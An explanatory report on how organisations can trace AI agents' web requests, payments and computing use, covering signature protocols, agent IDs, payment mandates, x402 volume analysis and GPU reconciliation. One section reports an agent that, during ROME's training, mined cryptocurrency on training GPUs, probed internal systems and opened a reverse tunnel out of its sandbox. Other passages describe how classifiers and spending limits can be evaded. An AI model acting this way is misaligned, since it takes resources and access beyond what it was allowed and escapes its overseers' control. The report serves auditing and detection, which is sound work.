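A valid signature establishes only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave delegation to other standards. In their example, a person's agent signs a request and a remote browser adds a second signature when it forwards the request. The two signatures show that the browser passed on a signed request, but they are no evidence that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

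The protocol identifies an operator or product. Meunier and Major advise against keys that stand for an individual person, because sites could use them for tracking. But agents can sign extra headers, so the research company could put a random value for each run in one and keep the list that matches values to runs. The office could quote the value in a complaint without learning anything about the analyst. However, the script in the van-price run makes its own requests, which would be unsigned unless the company routed them through software that adds a signature.

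Anyone who obtains a copy of a signature that covers only the site's name can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours and encourage agents to include the requested page in what they sign. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, warned that message signatures may not be secure enough for this use and proposed tying them to the encrypted connection. A stolen private key is a worse problem because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The key's owner can delete it from their directory, but sites keep accepting it until they refresh their copies, and the sample directory in the draft lets them wait a day.

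The standard is unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on 23 October 2025, according to its *Web Bot Auth* (2025). The group was due to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but it didn't adopt the draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, until 1 September. That draft will lapse on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish its identity, its purpose and the rate of requests that sites should expect.

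Adoption seems to be at an early stage. Only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index signed its requests. Other software also signs requests, since the draft allows for deployments that still use an older format. A personal blog post, *web-bot-auth*, reports that Cloudflare checks these signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, which could make them useful to many sites. None of this shows what share of agent traffic is signed, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests are not.

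### Proposals for identifying each run

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for every instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly a single chat session or, for an agent, a single run. Like the agent identifiers described earlier, the ID would lead to further information. In the basic version, deployers would link it to a published description of the system, a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or were created by it.

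Chan and colleagues illustrate the links between IDs with a user whose agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls, perhaps through several deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and, through its deployer, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could instead trace network addresses through internet providers, so IDs would mostly save time in this case. A careful user could also break the links by copying text from one session into another by hand, because the deployer would then see two unrelated instances.

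An ID is only useful if the recipient can trust that nobody altered it in transit, that its claimed author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can protect against alteration and forgery. The deployer also has to bind the ID to each output, so that an attacker can't attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. The information behind a genuine ID can still be wrong or out of date. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the published description.

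In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat the link to a legally responsible person or company as a separate process, which they call identity binding. Somebody verifies the identity of that person or company and ties it to the agent or its actions, much as a vehicle registry ties a licence plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the name so that the sites an agent visits don't need to see it. The intermediary could then disclose the name when there is a legal claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

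They also suggest that an ID could carry certificates, for example about which tools an agent can use or how much human oversight it has. But they caution that TRUSTe, later TrustARC, certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. Earlier research found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. If certificates for agents are as easy to get, the operators with the most to hide may be the most eager to get them.

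The research company can give each run its own credential and number this week, which will immediately help its own investigations. But an ID meant for outsiders, whatever its form, has little value until the vendor and the statistics office have software that reads it.

### Recognising agents that do not identify themselves

A site that receives an unsigned request can only infer who or what sent it from the visitor's traits. A network address at a cloud provider suggests that the visitor is a program, but the provider may later rent the same address to someone else, and several users can share one. The browser label is weak evidence because anyone can fake it, and an agent that drives an ordinary Chrome browser has a good reason to identify itself as Chrome. Many tests for telling people from programs look at navigation, such as how the visitor moves the mouse. Chan and colleagues already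 describe such tests as unreliable, and AI systems may learn to imitate human navigation.

A visitor's speed can also be a sign that it is an AI agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a site could more closely monitor visitors who act faster than an average person, or limit the functions they can use. They give no error rates, and rates measured on current agents may not hold for later ones, especially if operators add pauses.

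Even a fairly accurate test for undeclared agents could inconvenience many people. Suppose such agents make 5% of a site's 100,000 daily visits, and a test catches 90% of those visits but wrongly flags 2% of human visits. It would flag 4,500 visits by agents and 1,900 by people, so about 30% of the visits it slows down or blocks would be human.

These tests also only separate people from programs, while the site may want to separate agents from other programs. An agent started the van-price script, but the script looks like any other download program, and a timer could have produced the same requests. Even when a site correctly identifies a visitor as an agent, it does not know which product, run or principal is behind it, so it can block the visitor but cannot ask anyone to fix the fault.

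### Anonymity, gatekeeping and those who refuse

Many people have good reasons not to identify themselves online. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and deter whistleblowers. According to IETF minutes of a Web Bot Auth group meeting (2025), Eric Rescorla argued that anonymous browsing is good and that the group should concentrate on protecting sites from heavy traffic. Signing as a company partly addresses this concern, since the signature need not reveal the user. But a long-lived run that showed the same ID everywhere could still be tracked across sites, much as a cookie allows.

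*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets sites tell wanted from unwanted traffic and limit its rate without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect the statistics office from overload but would not help it find out whose script was faulty, so the system is better suited to limiting excessive traffic than to investigating incidents.

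Another worry is that a few large firms will decide whose agents can use the web. *DRAFT Charter*, an early version of the working group's charter, warned against new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. When the IETF set up the group, it circulated a text asking the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The protocol partly addresses this worry, because anyone with a web address can publish a key without approval from a central body.

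Sites that check signatures still choose which agents to admit, and many may leave that choice to the company that handles their traffic. If that company admits only a list of well-known agents, a small operator could sign every request correctly and still be blocked. A shop could also use signatures to recognise and block a price-comparison service. Decentralised identity systems would reduce the dependence on any one company, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) notes that they are more complex to build and coordinate. The risk seems to come less from the signatures than from how a few intermediaries use them, and the standard does not regulate that use.

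Signatures and IDs do not directly constrain anyone who refuses to use them. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again at another. An attacker may also steal an ID, so Chan and colleagues caution in *IDs for AI Systems* that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user could be blamed for somebody else's agent.

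Services can, however, encourage agents to identify themselves by turning away those without IDs or giving faster access to those with them. Chan and colleagues would require IDs mainly for large financial transfers and services that contact people, such as telephone networks, and would leave ordinary access open to agents without IDs. People who run agents on their own machines would need a free and simple way to get an ID, perhaps modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates that websites use for encryption.

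The data vendor can follow this advice fairly easily, because its customers already have accounts and it can require a separate credential for each run. The statistics office publishes its tables for everyone, including people who would rather not give their names. It can slow down an unidentified visitor that makes 20 requests a second, but it will probably have to keep serving agents whose operators it cannot identify.

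## Following the payments agents make

The statistics office has little more than a network address to trace, but the data vendor also has a payment. Banks and payment companies keep records of the purchase and know who their customers are. However, the research company's card statement shows only the date, the amount and the vendor's name for the $40 van-price history.

### One purchase, step by step

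The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to link an agent's payment to an instruction. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. It relies on mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. An open mandate sets conditions in advance, while a closed mandate covers one finished order.

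Suppose the analyst wants the price history but will be away when the agent finds it. The purchase takes six steps under the flow in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

1. Instruction: the agent restates the task as conditions, here a price history of used electric vans in four countries for at most $50.
2. Spending authority: the analyst reads the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen with no language model behind it, and approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. This produces two signed open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
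3. Merchant's request: the vendor prepares and signs an order for $40.
4. Authorisation: the agent signs two closed mandates that contain a hash of the order. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the analyst's limits and issues a token for this purchase. The vendor checks the order against the analyst's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order.
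5. Settlement: the card issuer approves the charge, and the money moves to the vendor.
6. Receipts: the payment processor signs one for the payment and the vendor signs one for the order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies which parties may be able to produce the mandates and receipts in a dispute, and which hashes must match. The table also lists the company's own records and the bank's records.

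| Record | Who can produce it | What an auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and run record | The research company | The analyst's request with the open mandates; the run's key with the key in the mandates |
| Checkout mandate and receipt | The agent's software; the vendor | The hash of the order with the hash in the mandate; the order with the analyst's conditions; the receipt's reference with the hash of the closed mandate |
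| Payment mandate and receipt | The agent's software; the credential provider; the card network; the payment processor | The order hash with the one in the checkout mandate; the amount with the limit; the receipt's reference with the hash of the closed mandate |
| Settlement | The card issuer; the vendor's bank | Amount, payee and date with the payment receipt |

As with the shared vendor key, the mandates identify a single run only if every run has its own key.

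An auditor who starts from the card charge cannot tell what the $40 bought, because the hash in the payment mandate reveals nothing about the goods. The auditor has to get the order from the vendor or from the agent's software. AP2 does not yet define an automatic way to request the order or how long anyone must keep it, so the company should store its own copy with the run's record.

The vendor's receipt confirms that the vendor accepted the mandate, but it doesn't prove delivery. Evidence that the file arrived has to come from somewhere else, such as the company's firewall log. An agent might also use one open mandate for several orders. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent to comply, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the credential provider would be wise to track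 which mandates it has already honoured.

In the vendor's dispute with the research company, the signed order could settle what the licence covers if the vendor included the terms in it, but it could not show who made the disputed downloads, because they involved no further payment.

### What card schemes and stablecoins record

Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for purchases by agents, and x402 is a protocol for paying through a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

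| Scheme | About the agent | About the principal | About the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Its signature on web requests | Data that lets the merchant recognise the consumer | What the agent declares it intends to do |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Its signature on the purchase, if it acts alone | A credential from the card issuer that ties a person to a card | Limits the person signed |
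| AP2 | Its public key, if it acts alone | A signature from the user, or from an agent provider that vouches for the user | Signed conditions and the order |
| x402 | The address of the wallet that pays | Nothing | Nothing on the blockchain; the seller knows what the payer requested |

Visa's scheme mainly helps a merchant recognise an agent. The *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* require the agent to sign its requests, much as in Web Bot Auth. Further signatures cover data about the consumer and the payment, though the payment data is optional. In VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa's Rubail Birwadker says that agents will also tell merchants what they intend to do. Because that statement comes from the agent, it is weaker evidence of purpose than conditions the principal signed.

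Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, resembles AP2. A summary by Legal Context Protocol describes three signed layers. The first, from the card issuer, ties a person to a card and lasts about a year. In the second, the person sets limits on the amount, type of merchant, place and time, which last from one to 30 days if the agent is to act alone. The third is a record of what the agent did, signed by the agent and valid for about five minutes. If the person confirms the final purchase instead, the agent only forwards the documents and signs nothing, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, a copy of the specification's introduction. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* says each party receives only the details it needs. This protects the consumer, but an investigator may have to collect those details from several companies.

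Coinbase and Cloudflare launched the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. It suits payments of a few cents or less, for which a card fee could exceed the price. Payers use stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. When an agent requests a paid resource, the seller's server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

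When an agent pays on a public blockchain, anyone can look up the paying address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. The blockchain doesn't record the web request, so the public record doesn't show what the agent bought. It also doesn't show that an agent was involved. Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?* that a scheduled script leaves an identical record, and that most participants don't use the registries where they could declare an agent's address.

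*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that regulated companies will need an "evidence envelope" for each payment that links the mandate, the budget, the other party's identity, the policy version in force, the quote, the payment, proof of delivery, the reconciliation record and the outcome of any escalation. An x402 ledger entry supplies only the payment. A company can add some of the other records by combining protocols, since AP2's published samples include a purchase that settles through x402. For x402 payments without mandates, the research company's tool gateway should at least store the blockchain's transaction number next to the run identifier, because nobody can recover that link from the blockchain later.

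### Grouping addresses and following funds

One owner can create thousands of blockchain addresses, so tracing begins by grouping addresses that probably belong together. In their 2013 study of Bitcoin, Meiklejohn and colleagues grouped addresses whose coins were spent in the same transaction. A Bitcoin payment can combine coins from several addresses, but each address's key must sign it, so one person or company probably holds all the keys. If one payment spends coins from addresses A and B, and another spends coins from B and C, all three addresses go into the same group.

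The rule fails when strangers deliberately combine their payments in one transaction to hide who paid whom. It can also make an exchange look like a single customer. Exchanges trade and store digital currency for many people and usually hold the keys themselves. They pool deposits and pay withdrawals from the pool, so an investigator who follows money into an exchange generally needs its customer records to find out whose money came out.

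The joint-signature rule is of little use for x402, because a single payer signs each authorisation. The facilitator submits the transaction, and an analyst who mistook the facilitator for the payer would merge all its customers into one group. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore grouped wallets on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, by linking those that received their money from the same source, often in identical amounts, and those whose addresses shared an ending unlikely to match by chance. The 112 busiest paying wallets accounted for just over half of all payments before grouping, and three operators accounted for just over half afterwards.

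Grouping wallets by a shared source of money can also be misleading. Ling and colleagues treated exchanges as boundaries, since two people who withdraw from the same exchange may have nothing else in common. Companies that manage wallets for other people's agents are harder to exclude. They may fund every customer's agents from one treasury, which looks the same as one operator funding its own fleet. Grouping the research company's 200 wallets is correct if the company funds them itself, but if it rents them from such a provider, the same method could group them with wallets used by unrelated companies' agents.

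### How much of the reported volume is real

Reported totals for x402 show many payments but little value. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain-tracing company, of more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million by September 2026. On Base, 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Hodge, whose employer TRM Labs also sells tracing tools, counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million across three blockchains. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the adjusted value at about $15.0 million, over 109.6 million transactions.

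An independent analysis suggests that purchases account for a small part of these payments. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They asked whether the money ever reached someone outside the payer's group.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a group that no money left | 21% | 54% |
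| To another wallet in the payer's group, which was not fully closed | 64% | 17% |
| Outside any group they identified | 15% | 29% |

In one group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the funder. In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Ling and colleagues traced the three wallets' first funds to wallets at the exchanges Binance and Gate.

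The following month, x402 announced that it had processed over 100 million payments. If that total included the 27 million, three wallets made about a quarter of the payments.

Such traffic costs its operator almost nothing because the facilitator pays the fees. It may also raise the operator's service in public rankings, which order services by number of payments. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intent, and they acknowledge that payments inside a group may record real business done off the blockchain. Some of their groupings could also be wrong. If they drop every group that rests on only one kind of evidence, the share of payments that stayed within a group is still 72%, down from 85%.

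They put the independent value between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached services in x402's main catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be manufactured. This range is too wide to estimate sales, but even its upper end is less than half the headline value.

Hodge reached a similar conclusion with a different method. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. Both his tests for agent activity exclude payers who repeatedly pay the same price, so they would miss an agent that keeps buying from one service. Four Pillars (2026) is more optimistic, citing an estimate by the data company Artemis that the artificial share of transactions fell from around 90% to the 20% range. The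 20% figure covers only later transactions, and it depends heavily on what an analyst counts as artificial.

### Forty payments of $49

Anti-money-laundering teams look for many payments in a short time (velocity), one large sum split into payments below a limit, unusual payees, and money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. The research company can check its own agents' payments for all of these patterns.

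Suppose the company limits each payment to $50. In one hour, eight of its agents each make five payments of $49 to the same payee.

| Rule | Value checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50 in one payment | $49 | No alert |
| More than $300 by one agent in an hour | $245 | No alert |
| More than three payments by one agent in an hour | 5 | Alerts for all eight agents |
| More than $1,000 to one payee in an hour, from all agents together | $1,960 | One alert |

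The limit of three payments comes from *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes machine-readable rules for agents and uses a bank's payment agent as an example. The limit works here only because each agent pays five times. If 14 agents shared the 40 payments, each could make three or fewer, but the payee would still receive $1,960. A limit on the total paid to each payee is therefore the better rule, and only a system that has access to every agent's payments can calculate that total.

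A seller could defeat it too, perhaps unintentionally, by using a new blockchain address for each sale. The total per address would then be $49, and the company would have to group the addresses before adding up the payments. Card payments are easier to group because the merchant's name or account usually stays the same.

The alert can fire even if nobody split a payment to avoid the limit. The vendor may sell each country's prices for $49, and eight agents may have needed five countries each. Or the agents may have bought the same five files eight times because none of them could see what the others had bought. Signed orders would show which happened. If the company finds 40 different files, it can dismiss the alert. If it finds five files bought eight times, it has wasted $1,715, which is useful to know even though nobody was dishonest. If it finds one $1,960 order that somebody split into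 40 payments, it has learned how its limit can be evaded.

### Which of the banks' rules carry over

Velocity limits designed for people would be almost useless for agents that buy data by the request. If a tenth of the company's 400,000 daily tool calls cost a cent each, its agents would make 40,000 payments a day, worth $400 in total. That is about eight an hour for each of the 200 agents, so a limit of three an hour would trigger alerts all day. Hodge observes that agents' payments fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold. Visa's *From bot to buyer* similarly reports that agents' purchases often resemble what older fraud systems are set to block, though Visa offers its own product as the solution.

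Some other warning signs are also unreliable. Identical, round amounts are normal for a service with a fixed price per request, though they can also suggest a script that generates fake trades. Most of x402's payers (73%) were active on only one day, so a wallet that someone uses for a day and abandons is not necessarily suspicious. Among payers in the self-dealing groups, only about 2% were active on just one day.

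The timing of payments is still of some use in identifying suspicious wallets. Ling and colleagues found that customers of listed services tended to pay at certain hours, while the wallets in closed groups paid at a nearly constant rate day and night. Given one payer of each kind, timing alone was enough to tell which was which 85% of the time. This fell to 78% for groups that were not fully closed. An honest agent on a fixed schedule would look like the suspicious wallets, so a company should not block payments on this evidence alone.

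New payees are still worth checking if the company has a settled list of suppliers. But a research agent's job includes finding new suppliers, and Hodge's stricter test counts paying more than one seller as a sign that the payer is a real agent. The example in *Policy Cards* requires escalation for payments of 1,000 or more to a new payee. A $49 payment would not reach that threshold, so the company would also have to total its payments to new payees.

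Rapid pass-through needs the most adjustment. An agent that resells a service may collect from a customer and pay its own supplier within seconds, so speed alone isn't suspicious. Ling and colleagues treat the return of money to whoever supplied it as a stronger sign. Funding many wallets from one treasury is ordinary, but a seller in an honest purchase has no reason to send its takings back to that treasury. The research company can check for such returns on a public blockchain. With card payments, it would see only refunds, and the banks would have to look for other returns.

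Banks' experience with these rules gives little reason to copy their thresholds. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) says fixed rules catch attacks in which single events look odd, such as rapid cash withdrawals with a cloned card. *CyberAId* (2026) describes a "structural false-positive problem" in rule-based anti-money-laundering systems at e-money companies, and says these systems have a limited ability to catch sophisticated splitting. Both papers propose replacements for such systems, and these are general assessments rather than measured false-alarm rates. A rate measured on human customers would be a poor guide to agents anyway, because agents' normal daily payments look so different from people's.

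Unlike a bank, the research company can compare each payment with the task, the order and the file that arrived. A $49 charge for a file that no run downloaded is worth investigating, even if the amount and timing are ordinary.

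## Metering computing time and other resources

Each payment has its own entry, with a payee and an amount, but most of what agents consume appears on the research company's monthly bill only as totals, such as millions of tokens or a number of GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one GPU rented for an hour. To check whether its agents' work accounts for those totals, the company has to know who measured the usage and in how much detail.

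| Resource | Who holds the meter | Precision | What the meter leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The model's developer; the tool gateway, if model requests also pass through it | Exact, for each request | Which run sent the request, unless the request names it |
| Processor and GPU hours | The cloud provider | From seconds to hours on demand; days to months for reserved machines | Whether the machine did anything |
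| Storage | The cloud provider | Amount held, at regular readings | Which run wrote the files |
| Outbound traffic | The cloud provider; the company's firewall | Amount of data sent | The contents |
| Service calls | The tool provider; the tool gateway | Exact, for each credential | Which agent made the call, if several share the credential |
| New accounts | Each outside service, for its own accounts only | Exact, but nobody holds the total | Accounts under a name the company does not recognise |
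| Running processes | The operating system of each machine | Exact, where a recorder runs | Machines without a recorder |

The billing intervals come from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulate AI. It rates billing records as highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, whereas a customer can often fake a name or address.

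But the bill counts the hours a machine was available, whether or not it was working. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate computing use. A theoretical estimate multiplies a chip's top speed by the rental time and an assumed level of activity, while an empirical estimate uses readings from the hardware. Such readings are easy to get. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine measurements from Nvidia GPUs every second, including power draw, memory use and temperature, without measurably slowing the work.

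### Reconciling 130 GPU-hours with 100

Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same thing and explaining any difference. For example, if one day's bill shows 130 GPU-hours but the company's task records add up to 100, the company has to explain the other 30.

The company first checks the provider's billing unit. If the 100 hours came from 40 rentals and the provider rounded each one up to the next full hour, rounding would add about half an hour per rental, or 20 hours in all. Suppose this provider bills by the second. Rounding then explains almost nothing, and the company works through the other explanations.

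| Check | What the company finds | GPU-hours explained | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | Six tasks failed and restarted, and the task records kept only the last attempt | 9 | 21 |
| Idle machines | An eight-GPU machine stayed on for 90 minutes after its task (12 GPU-hours), and others took time to start (1) | 13 | 8 |
| Unrecorded sub-agents | One run's credential started two more machines, for sub-agents that had no run number | 5 | 3 |
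| Unauthorised work | One GPU was busy from 02:10 to 05:10, and no run, retry or sub-agent matches it | Not yet known | 3 |

Each check needs a different log. The company can find the retries in the records of the software that launches runs, and the idle time in the power readings, since a working GPU draws far more power than an idle one. To trace the sub-agents, it needs the provider's list of which credential started each machine. If the credential is shared, those five hours would also remain unexplained.

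The last three hours cost $9 at the $3 rate from the van-price run, too little to trigger a spending alert. The explanation may be harmless: an engineer could have tested something, or a task that began the previous evening could appear under the wrong date. But somebody may also have stolen a key, or an agent may have been doing work that nobody requested. The credential that started the machine, the programs in its system log and the hosts it contacted would help to distinguish these possibilities. If those records don't exist, the company should report three unexplained hours rather than add them to the idle time.

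That temptation is stronger if the company estimates idle time instead of measuring it. If it had assumed 20 idle hours a day, for example, the gap would have closed before anyone looked at the busy GPU. Totals can also agree by accident, as when a task record overstates its time by three hours and hides three hours of unauthorised work. The company should therefore reconcile the records for each machine separately and count each stretch of time under only one explanation.

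The same comparison works for tokens and service calls, where the gateway's count should match the supplier's. It works badly for new accounts, because free accounts produce no bill. The company could search its agents' mailboxes for sign-up messages, which would find most accounts opened with a company address but would miss those opened with any other address.

Even a perfect match does not show that the agents did only what people asked, because the hours for a recorded task include any extra work an agent did during it.

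### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

One such case came to light while a team was training ROME, an open-source agent model that mainly does programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) presents the model, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the team as affiliated with Alibaba. The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with real tools and the training process rewards successful attempts. The attempts ran in sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain whatever the agent does.

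Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs for those attempts showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

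| What the team reports | Evidence it describes | What its account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reach internal systems | Firewall alerts | Which systems, and whether any attempt succeeded |
| Cryptocurrency mining on the training GPUs | Firewall alerts for traffic "consistent with cryptomining-related activity"; the team's statement that the agent diverted GPUs | GPU-hours, duration, proceeds, and whose wallet would have received them |
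| A reverse tunnel to an outside address | The team's statement that the agent set one up and used it | Who controlled the address, and what passed through the tunnel |
| The agent began these actions itself | Matching times; tool calls in the model's logs | The commands, and the number of attempts affected |

(A reverse tunnel is a connection that a machine inside a network opens to one outside, which can then send commands back in. It gets around firewalls that block only incoming connections.)

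The case is good evidence that an agent can misuse computing resources without being instructed to, but it shows little about how much the agent used. *Let It Flow* reports that mining raised operating costs but gives no figure. It also states that no task prompt requested mining or tunnelling. But agents read much more than their prompts, including files and downloaded software, and an outsider cannot check whether something in the sandbox suggested the idea without seeing the commands the agent ran. The account of the incident also does not explain how the traffic left the sandboxes, although the team's sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access.

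The paper describes the agent's behavior as "instrumental side effects" of training, whereas the headline that it "freed itself" suggests a planned escape. A later section discusses whether agents gather resources for their own ends.

No resource meter flagged the mining. The team had already reserved the GPUs for training, so mining on them would not necessarily have added hours to the bill. Low GPU activity would not have stood out either, because in this kind of training most attempts finish quickly and a few slow ones hold up the rest, leaving many GPUs underused. An agent that mined during those gaps would have made the GPUs look better used.

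A more detailed comparison of assigned and actual GPU use might have caught the mining. The team's software switches GPUs between attempting tasks and updating the model, so it has to track which job each GPU is assigned to. Comparing those assignments with power readings would reveal a GPU that was busy when it should have been idle. It would miss mining that ran alongside assigned work, unless that work slowed noticeably. The research company can similarly compare tasks of the same kind. If fitting a price trend usually takes two GPU-hours and one run used five, someone should investigate the extra three.

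### What a cloud provider can infer without reading the work

Cloud providers generally do not look at a customer's code or data, but they know which hardware the customer ordered and for how long. Many also track power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep their systems running. Workload classification uses this information to infer what kind of work a machine is doing.

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. They doubt that the classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial data centre. In such studies, researchers mostly ran the labelled workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, while customers' software and equipment vary much more. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator.

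Rahman and Tajdari tested the narrower question of whether a GPU is training a model. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. Some runs trained AI models, some used finished ones (inference), and the rest did unrelated work such as rendering video, scientific calculation or mining cryptocurrency. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly reported training in 3.06% of the cases without any. It can use a physical difference between training and inference. Training requires an extra backward pass through the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as just processing it.

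The researchers also tried to fool the classifier by mixing training with other work, slowing the chips down and imitating the pattern of cryptocurrency mining. The hardest disguises to detect came from an attacker who knew the classifier's inner workings. When the classifier had not seen the particular disguise before, it detected between 43% and 87% of the disguised training.

Even a low error rate can produce many false reports, as with the tests for undeclared agents on websites. If 10 of 1,000 customers were secretly training models, without any special disguise, and the error rates held for whole workloads, the provider would flag nearly all 10, along with about 30 others who were not training models.

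All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A customer who rents a machine usually can't falsify what the provider measures from outside it, but an organisation that owns its machines could falsify its own readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore discusses meters built into the chip, which would give more confidence that a report came from the hardware in question.

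Other clues are less reliable than they look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers, although some people expect training to use more precise numbers than inference. It also warns that workloads that seem to belong to different customers may be parts of one project.

For monitoring agents, the larger difficulty is that the classifier can't show whether anybody asked for the work, which is what the research company wants to know. An agent that writes fraudulent emails and one that summarises van prices both rely on inference, often on the model developer's machines, and their power readings would probably look much the same. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved whether providers' data can reveal that an inference workload involves malicious cyberactivity.

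Hidden cryptocurrency mining is easier to detect because it is a different kind of computation. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues that used a processor's built-in counters to look for it. Gangwal's team predicted that miners could escape detection by mining less intensively, though they would then earn less.

Providers could learn more from these readings by combining them with what customers tell them. Heim and colleagues outline a process for very large AI workloads in which the provider asks the customer what the hardware is for, runs a classifier to check the answer, and follows up when the result is inconclusive. The research company could do this on a small scale by labelling each rented machine with a run number, a type of work and an expected duration. It could then easily find a machine labelled "price trend, two hours" that draws full power all night,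 without reading the machine's files.

### Who has to identify cloud customers

When a workload looks suspicious, the provider next needs to identify the customer behind it. Heim and colleagues report that providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details and network addresses, much of which a customer can fake. In the United States, the rules on how thoroughly providers must check customers' identities are unsettled, and they concern foreign access to advanced computing rather than agents.

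In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure providers to run customer identification programmes. Providers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains, report transactions that could let a foreign person train certain large AI models. The proposal also covered free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). It has apparently never taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not finalised, though the entry relies on a copy of the document from March 2025.

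A narrower interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in certain countries. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Data centres that already rent that much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

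Suppliers must ask whether the data centre's customers include companies from those countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it is a warning sign if a data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information. A licence condition in the Federal Register requires recipients of chips exported to China to screen out unauthorised remote users.

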